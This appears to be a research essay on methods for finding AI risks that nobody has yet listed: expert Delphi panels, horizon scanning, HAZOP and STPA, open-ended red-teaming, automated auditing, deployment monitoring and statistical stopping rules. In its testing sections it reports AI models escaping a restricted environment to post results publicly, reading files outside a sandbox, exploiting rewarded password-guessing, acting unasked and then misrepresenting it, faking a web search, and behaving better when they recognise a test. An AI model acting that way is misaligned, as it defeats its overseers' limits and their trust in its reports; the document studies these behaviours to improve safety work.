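The main recent exercise on AI did not do this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run from September to November 2025, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm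 meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw the earlier ratings and reasons and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers.

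"Overreliance and unsafe use", the subdomain that includes emotional dependence, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale did not fully capture. The scale had ten areas of harm, such as financial loss and privacy, but none was specifically mental health. A developer that used the severity ranking to choose its candidate risks could drop emotional dependence partly because of the scale's design.

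The study was about priorities, so finding no new hazards was not a failing. But the experts' written comments showed that the rating scale had no place for harm to AI systems themselves. The experts struggled to rate this risk, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading its low scores as a judgement that it is unimportant. With little extra work, a developer running its own Delphi study could collect such comments by asking in the first round which risks are missing, then send the answers to everybody in the second.

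### Scanning for weak signals

Horizon scanning is a search for early signs of developments that are still marginal. Practitioners call these signs weak signals, and a complaint on a user forum might be one. Conservation scientists have long run horizon scans every year, and *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* describes how.

Twenty core participants each suggested at least two issues that they thought were emerging, globally important and not widely known among conservationists. They also consulted others, so at least 369 people contributed ideas. The participants then read a description of about 200 words for each of the 81 resulting issues and scored each issue from 1 to 1,000. An issue got a high score only if it was both poorly known and likely to have substantial effects. The organisers converted each person's scores into ranks and used the average ranks to shorten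 the list.

This scoring rule suits an open-ended search because a well-known danger scores close to 1 no matter how serious it is. Biological weapons would rank near the bottom of an AI scan, which is appropriate because signatories of the Code must assess them anyway. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts scored only severity, so familiar dangers could rank highest.

The organisers need to check how broadly participants word their issues. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, a scan with 27 participants, notes that very broad issues typically outscore specific ones because they cover so much. "Harm to public services" would probably score higher than "a surge in helpline calls after an update", although the second would be more useful to a developer.

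For *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation* (2026), 18 experts looked for signals by talking to colleagues and searching social media, news, blogs, podcasts, official reports and recent papers. Several of these are informal sources that the systemic risk taxonomy left out. Someone scanning for risks from companion apps could read the forums where users discuss each update, and would probably learn about distress there well before a journal reported it.

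A weak signal often means little at first, so scanners need to check it again later. The conservation group publishes a new scan each year, and BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* reports that the latest covers 15 issues, including new AI tools. Signatories of the Code could scan before each six-monthly update of a Model Report and recheck signals they had set aside. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* finds that the field has no standard guidance on reporting how scanners identified, selected and prioritised their findings, so signatories would have to decide for themselves what to record.

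### How the forecasts fared

The forecasts from one biosecurity scan can be checked against later events. *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014) describes a two-phase search for species that might reach Great Britain and damage its wildlife. The researchers considered 591 species and rated 93 as at least a medium risk. Their greatest concern was the quagga mussel, a small freshwater shellfish. According to *Trouble on the horizon*, it turned up in the UK five months after the scan came out.

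This was an impressive forecast, but biologists had known about the quagga mussel for a long time. Roy and colleagues added the judgement that it was likely to arrive in Britain and do harm there. *Trouble on the horizon* argues that listing species is not really horizon scanning, and that scanners should look for new issues arising from changes in areas such as politics, the economy and technology. By that standard, the scan ranked known hazards for a new place. This is still useful, and the equivalent for an AI developer would be to ask which harms already seen with other companies' models will soon appear in its own.

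One success is also little evidence of how well the scan judged the other 92 species, or of how many harmful species arrived that weren't on the list. Counting those missed species would be the best way to measure an open-ended search. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, observe that people count scans as successes when listed species appear, although there is limited evidence that the scans do any net good. A correct warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and *Trouble on the horizon* reports that follow-up on the British scan was weak.

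*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites a Delphi exercise on health that proved accurate on 14 of 18 issues, so experts can sometimes anticipate developments well in advance. Scans that aim for novelty are more relevant to unlisted risks but harder to score, because it can take many years to learn whether an obscure issue mattered. On the available evidence, scanning identifies little-known issues, but nobody has shown how many important ones it misses.

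### Working from the structure of a system

Elicitation and scanning both depend on somebody having noticed something. Safety engineers have methods that produce candidates mechanically, from a description of the system.

The best-known method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which came from the chemical industry. A team divides a plant into sections, states what each is supposed to do, and applies a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For a pipe that carries coolant to a reactor, "no" prompts the team to ask what would happen if the flow stopped, and "reverse" what would happen if it ran backwards. Most combinations are harmless or absurd, but the team has to consider each one before dismissing it.

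The team can apply the same words to a chatbot's memory, which is supposed to recall what a user has said before. With "no", they could imagine a companion that forgets a user overnight, and with "other than", one that recalls somebody else's secrets. "More" might lead them to a specific harm they could identify without having read about it, in which a user wants to forget a bereavement but the chatbot keeps bringing it up.

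Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered HAZOP for AI but chose not to use it, partly because HAZOP assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent. This objection is fair for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to deviate from, but weaker for the features a developer builds around the model, such as memory.

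They preferred System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control. The analysts first decide which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, which actions the controllers can take and what feedback they receive. Next they consider four ways in which each action could be unsafe, and finally they work out what might cause it. If the controller is the developer of the companion chatbot and the action is releasing an update to its personality, the third step might look like this:

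| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The chatbot discourages users from seeing friends, and the developer releases no correction |
| The controller takes it when it is harmful | An update makes the chatbot colder towards people who are already attached to it |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The update goes out before the companies behind the apps have heard about it |
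| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The developer halts a gradual release halfway, so a user's companion has one personality on her phone and another on her laptop |

The last of these would be easy to miss in a brainstorming session. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can also occur when every component is working properly, because the system can still reach a state in which a controller does something unsafe. In the example, the update could install correctly and still cause a crisis.

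### STPA inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based their analysis on what real developers have published. The controllers in their diagram were a safety and security team, the software engineers and the agent. They identified eight hazards, including safeguards that don't match what the model can do. One unsafe action was the safety team shutting down the agent only after it had produced something harmful. The cause might be a slow approval procedure or an alert stuck in a queue, neither of which a test of the model would reveal.

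They also checked published safety frameworks for missing controllers, and found a named authority that could expand a model's deployment but none that could reduce it. They then traced how ordinary variation builds up, and found that an agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the baseline against which people judge its later work. If the agent has a systematic bias, that bias could end up in the tests meant to catch it.

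Carlucci and colleagues chose to study loss of control, so they found new ways a listed harm could occur. Some are familiar to any safety engineer, such as slow decisions and reviewers who trust a machine too much. The contaminated baseline seems less obvious. They had no data from inside a company and could not confirm that any of these problems occurs in practice. They also say other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards.

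The break-in at Hugging Face, a month after the paper, followed a similar pattern. In STPA's terms, the staff who let the test continue after an alert were a controller that failed to take a necessary action. This is only modest support for the method, since a warning about late intervention would fit many accidents, but it suggests that the analysts focused on a sensible kind of failure.

Carlucci and colleagues used language models to propose some of the scenarios, and warn that this can skew which ones analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to this kind of AI-assisted tool. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model and a tampered system description that misdirects the whole analysis. These are fairly ordinary failures of record-keeping and security, but analysts normally apply STPA to systems such as aircraft or medical pumps rather than to their own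 software.

### Environment, threat source and capability

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have a framework for advanced AI that breaks a threat into the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes it possible. Analysts combine the three to describe unacceptable outcomes, called red lines, and scenarios that could contribute to them, called yellow lines.

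Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used this analysis to choose seven areas of risk: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. It tested 18 models on them, and none crossed a red line. Most of these areas fit within the Code's four specified risks. Collusion is the least familiar, though researchers had described it before.

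The framework's treatment of threat sources is more promising. The page for the current version of AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists four: malicious outsiders, a model's own tendency to undermine control, human error or a model's misjudgement, and a mismatch between technology and institutions. The last two make a team consider harm that nobody intends. For example, a team might combine a companion app as the environment, emotional conversation as the capability and a mismatch with institutions as the source. It would then have to ask which institutions would be unprepared, and helplines are a natural answer.

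The seven test areas have changed little in the current version. None is specifically about accidents, although accidents are one of the framework's four domains. The method can therefore lead to questions beyond the familiar list, but its published results have mostly stayed within it.

### Who gets asked

The usual objection to expert panels, and a strong one, is that people who specialise in known risks will name those risks. To join the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, so the panel came from existing fields. About 79% of the panel were from Europe or North America. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* acknowledges that its results reflect who took part.

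The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged that AI users and other affected people were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. A panel recruited for professional experience would include such people only by chance. Hemming and colleagues find that seniority, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will make good judgements, and they recommend a group of 10 to 20 people who differ in background, age and specialism. Their advice is about making estimates, but variety surely matters more when the task is to think of new risks.

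Structural methods have the same problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as a loss. Carlucci and colleagues took the perspective of a developer and its executives, so their six losses include revenue and reputation but no direct harm to the public. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a loss as a violation of something a stakeholder values, which makes room for harms other than death and property damage. Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA to three AI systems, and for image generators they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. They note that community-based research can uncover harms that purely technical evaluations overlook.

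For the companion chatbot, the developer could ask current and former users, their families, and people who answer helpline calls. A helpline volunteer who has taken calls after an earlier update may know more about this risk than anyone who studies AI. Before hearing from any expert, each person could privately write down what has gone wrong or what they fear, without having to estimate a probability. The developer could then add their answers to the list that everyone scores.

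But people affected by a product know mainly about harm that has already begun. They cannot describe the effects of an ability that exists only in an unreleased model, and outside experts may not know about the ability either. The developer's staff can learn about it by experimenting with the model.

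## Testing and monitoring models without a fixed target

Most tests that a developer runs on an unreleased model check for problems someone has already thought of. Open-ended red-teaming is meant to find new ones, so testers look for any behaviour or ability that could cause harm, not only those in categories chosen beforehand.

The companion chatbot shows how open-ended testing differs from other testing. In a benchmark test, the developer gives the model a fixed set of questions, perhaps 500 about medication, and counts the right answers. In adversarial testing of a safeguard, testers try to make the chatbot give forbidden advice about weapons despite its filters. Bug-hunters look for departures from the design, such as a voice that cuts out mid-sentence. An open-ended tester might talk to the chatbot every evening for two weeks and write down anything that could hurt someone, including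 features that work as intended. For example, the chatbot could do harm by repeatedly reminding a woman of every quarrel with her sister, even though this isn't a bug and no filter would stop it.

The open-ended testing in Measure 3.2 of the Code is narrower, because it starts from a risk that the signatory has already identified.

### From a finding to a risk model

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how such a search could fit into the rest of risk management. The developer first covers the known risks in the literature. During training, its own staff and outside testers explore the model systematically. Both groups need relevant expertise and enough time, resources and access to the model, and the developer should promise not to suppress or interfere with what outsiders find.

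Campos and colleagues don't say how much time or access is enough. Access seems especially important, because a tester who sees only the finished product could miss an ability that its filters hide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 10% for this kind of search, because the developer described its internal red-teamers but did not clearly commit them to finding new kinds of risk.

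Their example of something testers might discover is long context, a model's ability to take in a great deal of text at once. Suppose a developer has assessed biological risk based on what the model learned in training. With long context, the model can also learn from documents a user supplies. This is a new route to a listed harm, so the developer has to revise its assessment.

Most findings won't need this much work, so Campos and colleagues suggest sorting them in stages and reviewing a finding more thoroughly as it proves significant. Early on, reviewers might draw a fishbone diagram, which groups the possible causes of a problem into branches. For a serious new risk, the developer writes a scenario that breaks the path to harm into separate steps, then turns the scenario into a risk model by estimating how likely the steps are and how severe the harm would be.

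Nuclear and aviation engineers model risks with event trees, which follow what could happen after a first event, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. An AI developer then uses its risk model to decide what to measure and which safeguards to build.

### What people notice

Two accounts from 2026 show what people can find by using a model or reading its work, although neither describes a planned open-ended red-teaming session.

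OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on one task for a very long time. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it followed the task's own instructions, which called for publication. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted the results on a public website.

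OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because each step could look acceptable on its own. It then restored limited access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the other account. While reviewing an early part of the model's training, people noticed that some computer tasks rewarded destructive actions. A small share of the tasks showed a login screen but gave no password, so the model was rewarded for guessing one. Anthropic built a test from new tasks and found that all its production models tried to guess login details every time. It then checked every training environment of this type and found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible.

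Anthropic had tested new environments beforehand, but with older models that could not find some of the tricks. It also had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods. A search can therefore become inadequate simply because the model has improved.

In one of thousands of trials, an external testing partner also saw the new model read files outside its restricted environment. The partner then searched its records and found that an earlier model had done the same without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own tests, caught both this mild case and more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests. This is good evidence for bringing in third parties, as Campos and colleagues recommend.

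### One model probing another

People can hold and read only so many conversations. In automated auditing, one AI model probes another across many simulated situations. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, works as follows:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore.
2. An auditor model plays the user, invents the results of any tools, and talks to the target model over many turns.
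3. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.
4. People read the most concerning transcripts.

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seed instructions on every target, producing 362 transcripts per model. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 included about 4,100 sessions based on 2,100 scenarios, with several dozen scores for each session.

People can use the scores to decide which transcripts to read. In the Petri 2.0 results, xAI's Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. When Anthropic examined the transcripts, it found that the model repeatedly did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned. Separate scores for initiative and deception would not have described that combination.

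Automated auditing is only partly open-ended, because people think of most of the situations it tests. Anthropic advises people writing seed instructions to brainstorm broadly, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. The auditor improvises within each situation, but it will probably not bring up crisis helplines if nobody has thought of them.

Audits can also miss behaviour that the seed instructions do cover, partly because models often recognise a test and may behave better in it. The changes in Petri 2.0 led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models said they were being tested. But the changes also made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. Some models overlooked them, and that alone could explain a lower score.

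*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports how often audits of coding tasks could pass for real sessions. The average rate was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code.

Conversation length also affects what an audit finds. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared versions of a model trained on differently filtered data, with 1,500 audits of each. One kind of filtering reduced concerning behaviour in audits of up to 30 turns, but not in audits of up to 10. The paper suggests, but did not test, that short conversations rarely create sustained pressure. People may use a companion app for months, so even 30 turns could be far too few to test one.

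*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) identifies the auditor's ability as another limit. It also notes that Petri's absolute scores vary with the mix of situations, while comparisons between models remain informative. A developer can therefore learn from these scores that its new model behaves worse than the last one, but not how often users will encounter the problem.

### Learning from real use

To monitor for risks it has not identified in advance, a developer needs records of real conversations, which it can analyse without staff reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, used AI models to find broad patterns in a million conversations with Claude. One purpose was to watch for "unknown unknowns" when new capabilities launched.

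*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more targeted search at OpenAI. AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. They were not told which faults to expect. In one case, ChatGPT responded to an ambiguous request by writing code that deleted whole rows of a spreadsheet, and the user lost data. In another, it ended almost every message with the same offer, eight times in a row, until the user objected. Each offer was harmless on its own, so a test of single replies would probably have missed the problem.

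Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. That makes mood a useful signal, but it must also produce false alarms, since people get upset for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The method could also miss emotional dependence, because someone becoming dependent on a chatbot may enjoy every conversation.

Developers normally have to wait until after release to analyse how a model behaves in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues partly avoid this wait in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. An automated audit then searched the new replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

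The audit's main success was finding "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI had not tracked this behaviour when it released the model, and the audit would have revealed it before release. But the researchers ran this test after the fact, on one fairly common behaviour, and they call the evidence limited.

They also calculated how rare a behaviour could be before their audit of a later model, GPT-5.4, might miss it. They sampled about 700,000 replies and assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in one reply in 35,000 should appear about 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%. The audit could more easily miss rarer behaviours. If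 100 million people each received one reply a week, a behaviour slightly rarer than one in 35,000 could still occur almost 3,000 times a week.

Forecasts of known problems could also be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real service, and those differences may be fixable.

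For "emotional reliance", which is closer to the companion example, they predicted 10.6 and the real figure was 32.1. Assuming no change from the previous model would have been slightly more accurate. The simulation also left out conversations through the interface that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, so it would not have covered those companies' companion apps.

Outsiders can try the same method on public data. Using 100,000 conversations from a public collection, the researchers correctly predicted about 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave less. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

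Privacy limits this work. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that even a summary of many conversations can leak personal details, such as an email address beside a question about anxiety medication. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) recommends analysing only the AI's replies, and checking detectors on synthetic or outside conversations so that staff need not routinely read users' chats. This advice is sensible for known risk factors, but Sheahan's method depends on how users react, so a developer that followed the advice strictly would lose one of its better ways of finding unexpected risks.

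### Whether AI systems can do the searching

AI systems clearly increase the volume of testing. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, while experts read hundreds by hand. It is harder to establish whether an AI judge can identify which findings matter.

Sheahan tested this by comparing the severity scores of AI judges with those of human experts. GPT-5 came closer to the experts than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than o1. GPT-5 was also better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. The trend is encouraging, but the test used problems that experts could already recognise and rate, so it can't show how a judge would treat a harm that the experts had not thought of.

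Judges can also be right by luck. Sheahan describes "a fortunate catch" in which a judge flagged a conversation because the user seemed distressed. The distress was part of a message the user had asked ChatGPT to polish. The message pleaded with someone for a gift card, which is a common pattern in scams.

Judge models may share blind spots with the models they assess. Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 to judge its successor, Mythos 5.1, and found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The effect was small, and Mythos 5.1 was not the judge in that audit, but this bias is a good reason to include judges from other companies, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0.

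Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked whether a draft of the assessment had left out anything important. The model reported no material misrepresentation, but pointed out that the list of blind spots omitted some known gaps, including limited coverage of rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviours that rare. The review was useful, though it mostly found concerns that staff had already raised.

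For now, it seems best to let AI systems search widely and have people decide what to pursue. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge did not flag, to find out what it misses.

### When strange behaviour becomes a risk

Much of what such searches find is odd but harmless. Anthropic asked a model to count how many alerts in a row had gone without a human response. The model reset the counter after inventing a colleague who told it "well done". This might waste a few minutes in an office, but it could be dangerous in a hospital that used the count to decide when to wake a doctor.

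A developer therefore has to connect the behaviour to a harm. It should start by describing the behaviour precisely. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests whether AI auditors can find behaviours that researchers have planted in a model, gives "The model behaves strangely" as an example of a bad answer. The developer then has to show that the behaviour occurs in realistic conditions and establish who could get hurt, what else would have to go wrong, and whether the model has the abilities the harm would require. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is organised similarly, with a threat model and specific pathways to harm before the evidence on training and capabilities.

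The circumstances of one incident are a poor guide to severity. Anthropic rated the case of the files outside the restricted environment as low severity, partly because the model hid nothing and altered nothing beyond the test. That describes the incident fairly, but a risk assessment also has to consider what the same tendency could lead to with other tools or a different task.

ChatGPT's habit of ending messages with an offer is a good example of how to make the connection. Sheahan classed it as a borderline breach of OpenAI's rules, and in an office assistant it is merely annoying. In a companion app, it might keep lonely users talking later each night and so add to emotional dependence. The developer could investigate this in four steps:

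1. Check whether the model has the habit in a realistic companion app.
2. Compare users who receive the offers with users who don't, to see whether the offers prolong conversations.
3. Follow willing users over several months to see whether longer conversations lead to dependence.
4. Estimate how many people use apps in which this could happen.

The third step is the hardest and slowest. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* cautions that finding a risk factor in a conversation is not evidence that the user came to harm, so the first two steps cannot replace the third. But the developer should record the risk without waiting for the third step, because a plausible scenario with some evidence for its first steps is enough to meet the Code's low threshold for candidates.

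## When a search has gone far enough

A developer that has read the catalogues, consulted outsiders and tested its model still has to decide when to stop looking for risks. It cannot wait for proof that none are left, because finding nothing new could mean either that the model is safe or that the search was poor. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, makes this point about automated software testing, where a tool can try random inputs for a year and still miss a flaw.

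Planners in older industries miss even familiar hazards. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* compared written work plans from three British projects with the hazards that the planners should have identified from existing knowledge. At most 6.7% of the plans covered every hazard they should have. The plans for the best project, in the nuclear industry, covered 89.9% of the hazards, and those for a railway project covered 72.8%.

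EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, acknowledges that it is difficult to declare a search for hazards complete. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, objects to the stronger claim that completeness is impossible, arguing that any decent method comes with a test of relative completeness. For example, a HAZOP team studying a chatbot can show that it applied every guide word to every feature on its diagram, but not that the diagram includes every feature. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, similarly expects analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

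A developer can therefore describe what its search covered. It can also try to estimate how much the search missed, with two methods that ecologists use when they cannot count every animal. The Code, the ISO standards and the NIST framework do not require these estimates.

### Two teams and their overlap

In capture–recapture, an ecologist catches some frogs, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

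For hazards, two teams take the place of the two catches. Suppose the developer's staff find 30 hazards in the companion chatbot, and an outside team working independently finds 24. Twelve hazards are on both lists. The staff therefore found half of the outsiders' hazards, which suggests that they found about half of all the hazards there are. If the lists contain A and B hazards, with m in common, then:

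Estimated total = A × B / m = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Between them the teams found 42 different hazards (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 of the estimated 60 remain. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, recommends correcting the estimate slightly by adding one to each of the three numbers and subtracting one from the result, which gives a total of about 59.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the formula from the assumption that the teams are independent. Of the 30 hazards that the staff found, the outsiders found 12 and missed 18. If the teams are independent, the outsiders should have found the same proportion of the hazards that the staff missed. They found 12 hazards that the staff missed, so both teams probably missed another 18.

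Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied it to the hazard lists of two companies competing for a British defence contract. An independent safety auditor compared the lists halfway through the assessment, and a second auditor, who had not seen the first result, did so at the end.

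| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on the first company's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on the second company's list | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The halfway figures leave out some optional features that the project later abandoned. By the end, the companies seemed to have missed about one hazard between them, and Caseley and colleagues suggest that the process had matured. But the estimated total number of hazards also fell by about 20, which may be partly because of how the two auditors matched the entries. The comparison was still useful because the Ministry of Defence could tell the winning company what it might have left out.

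### The chance that the next report is new

The other method, Good–Turing estimation, comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on German ciphers. It estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new hazard as roughly the share of reports so far that describe a hazard no other report mentions. If most reports do, there are probably many more hazards to find.

The two teams made 54 reports. Twelve hazards appear twice and the other 30 appear once, so the estimate is 30/54, or about 56%.

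With only two lists, this figure is probably too high. It measures how many of each team's reports the other team had missed, but a third team's report would be new only if both teams had missed the hazard. If 18 of 60 hazards remain unfound, as capture–recapture suggests, only about 30% of a third team's reports would be new.

Good–Turing is better suited to a long series of separate reports, such as those from thousands of test sessions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the largest error to expect. At 95% confidence, an estimate from 54 reports could be wrong by as much as about 70 percentage points. Reducing that limit to below ten points would take about 2,600 reports, though the actual error will often be smaller than the limit.

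Developers may also check the estimate repeatedly and stop as soon as it looks good, which makes them more likely to stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and this limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. The paper compares its method to a gambler who bets, session after session, that the chance is below a chosen level. The gambler tends to lose while the chance is higher and to win once it is lower, so a large fortune is strong evidence that the chance has fallen far enough.

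This method was tried on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure. Using a cheap but imperfect AI judge cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions required to 8,943.

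A 10% chance of a new failure per session is still high for a product with millions of users. To be 95% confident that the chance is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million sessions without a new failure.

### Why a search can look more complete than it is

Suppose both teams had started from the same catalogue and had 20 findings in common. The formula then gives 30 × 24 / 20 = 36. The teams have found 34 different hazards, so only about two seem to remain. The Good–Turing figure also falls, from 56% to 26%. The search looks nearly complete because the teams used the same catalogue, even though they found fewer hazards than before.

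A developer can partly correct for this by setting aside whatever came from the catalogue. If 15 of the shared findings came from it, the teams are left with 15 and 9 findings, 5 of them shared. The estimated total outside the catalogue is then 27, so the teams have found 19 and would have missed 8. But two teams with the same training or with the same AI model suggesting ideas may still think alike.

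Even fully independent teams can get a misleading result if some hazards are harder to find than others. For example, there might be 20 obvious hazards that any team would notice and 40 subtle ones, of which each team finds four. Each team then has 24 findings, and the two lists probably share only the 20 obvious hazards. The estimated total is 24 × 24 / 20, or about 29. Together the teams have found 28, so the search looks almost finished when 32 hazards remain.

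This bias also appears in practice. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on inspections of documents whose true number of defects was known. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find. Geer describes another remedy, from research at Bell Labs, which is to group faults of similar difficulty and estimate the total for each group separately. Each group then needs enough faults for some to appear on more than one list.

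Both estimates also require someone to decide when two reports describe the same hazard. In the defence project, one company listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while the other wrote "Human error". In the chatbot example, if a reviewer matched three more pairs of entries, the overlap would rise from 12 to 15. The estimated total would then fall from 60 to 48, and the estimated number of missing hazards from 18 to nine, although nobody had found anything new. Estimates can also be too high. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the Good–Turing estimate.

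Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing safeguards would not deal with it. Under this rule, dependence developed through late-night conversations and dependence developed through flattery are separate failures if they need different remedies. The developer should settle the rule before seeing the lists, and the person who applies it should not know which answer the developer prefers.

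High overlap between teams' findings is weak evidence that little remains to be found. Low overlap is usually good evidence that much remains, and the main exception is when teams divide up the work. If one studies cyberattacks and the other mental health, their findings will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

Neither estimate accounts for severity. Eighteen missing hazards could all be minor, or one could be catastrophic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper bound on expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited damage.

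### Simpler rules for stopping

El-Emam and Laitenberger found that few software organisations had an established procedure for deciding when to stop inspecting, so most presumably relied on judgement. Judgement can be quite good. In a study cited by Briand and colleagues, inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, and their median error was zero. But outsiders cannot easily check such a judgement, and it is probably less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of harm than for defects in a document.

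Many researchers who conduct interviews stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. Suppose the developer interviews 30 users of companion apps. The first ten mention 14 different hazards, the next ten add four, and the last ten add none. The developer could reasonably stop interviewing users but should switch to other methods, because the users' families or a month of long test conversations might reveal hazards that no user would mention. A developer should conclude that the whole search is saturated only after several very different methods have stopped producing anything important.

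A fixed budget, such as six people for eight weeks, is easy to plan and to check. If the developer sets it early, it also protects the search from managers who want to release the model sooner. But a budget measures effort, and some searches need much more effort than others. Böhme describes how Google gave more than 50 software projects roughly equal testing time, although testing stopped making progress on some within hours and kept finding things in others for days. A budget works well as a minimum, but it is a poor reason to stop if the team found a serious new hazard on the last day.

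A quota is harder to defend. According to Geer, Bell Labs once required reviewers to find between a minimum and a maximum number of faults per page. Briand and colleagues warn that inspectors with such a target may be tempted to find just enough faults to meet it. A team that had to find 40 hazards could easily do so by splitting each of ten hazards into four.

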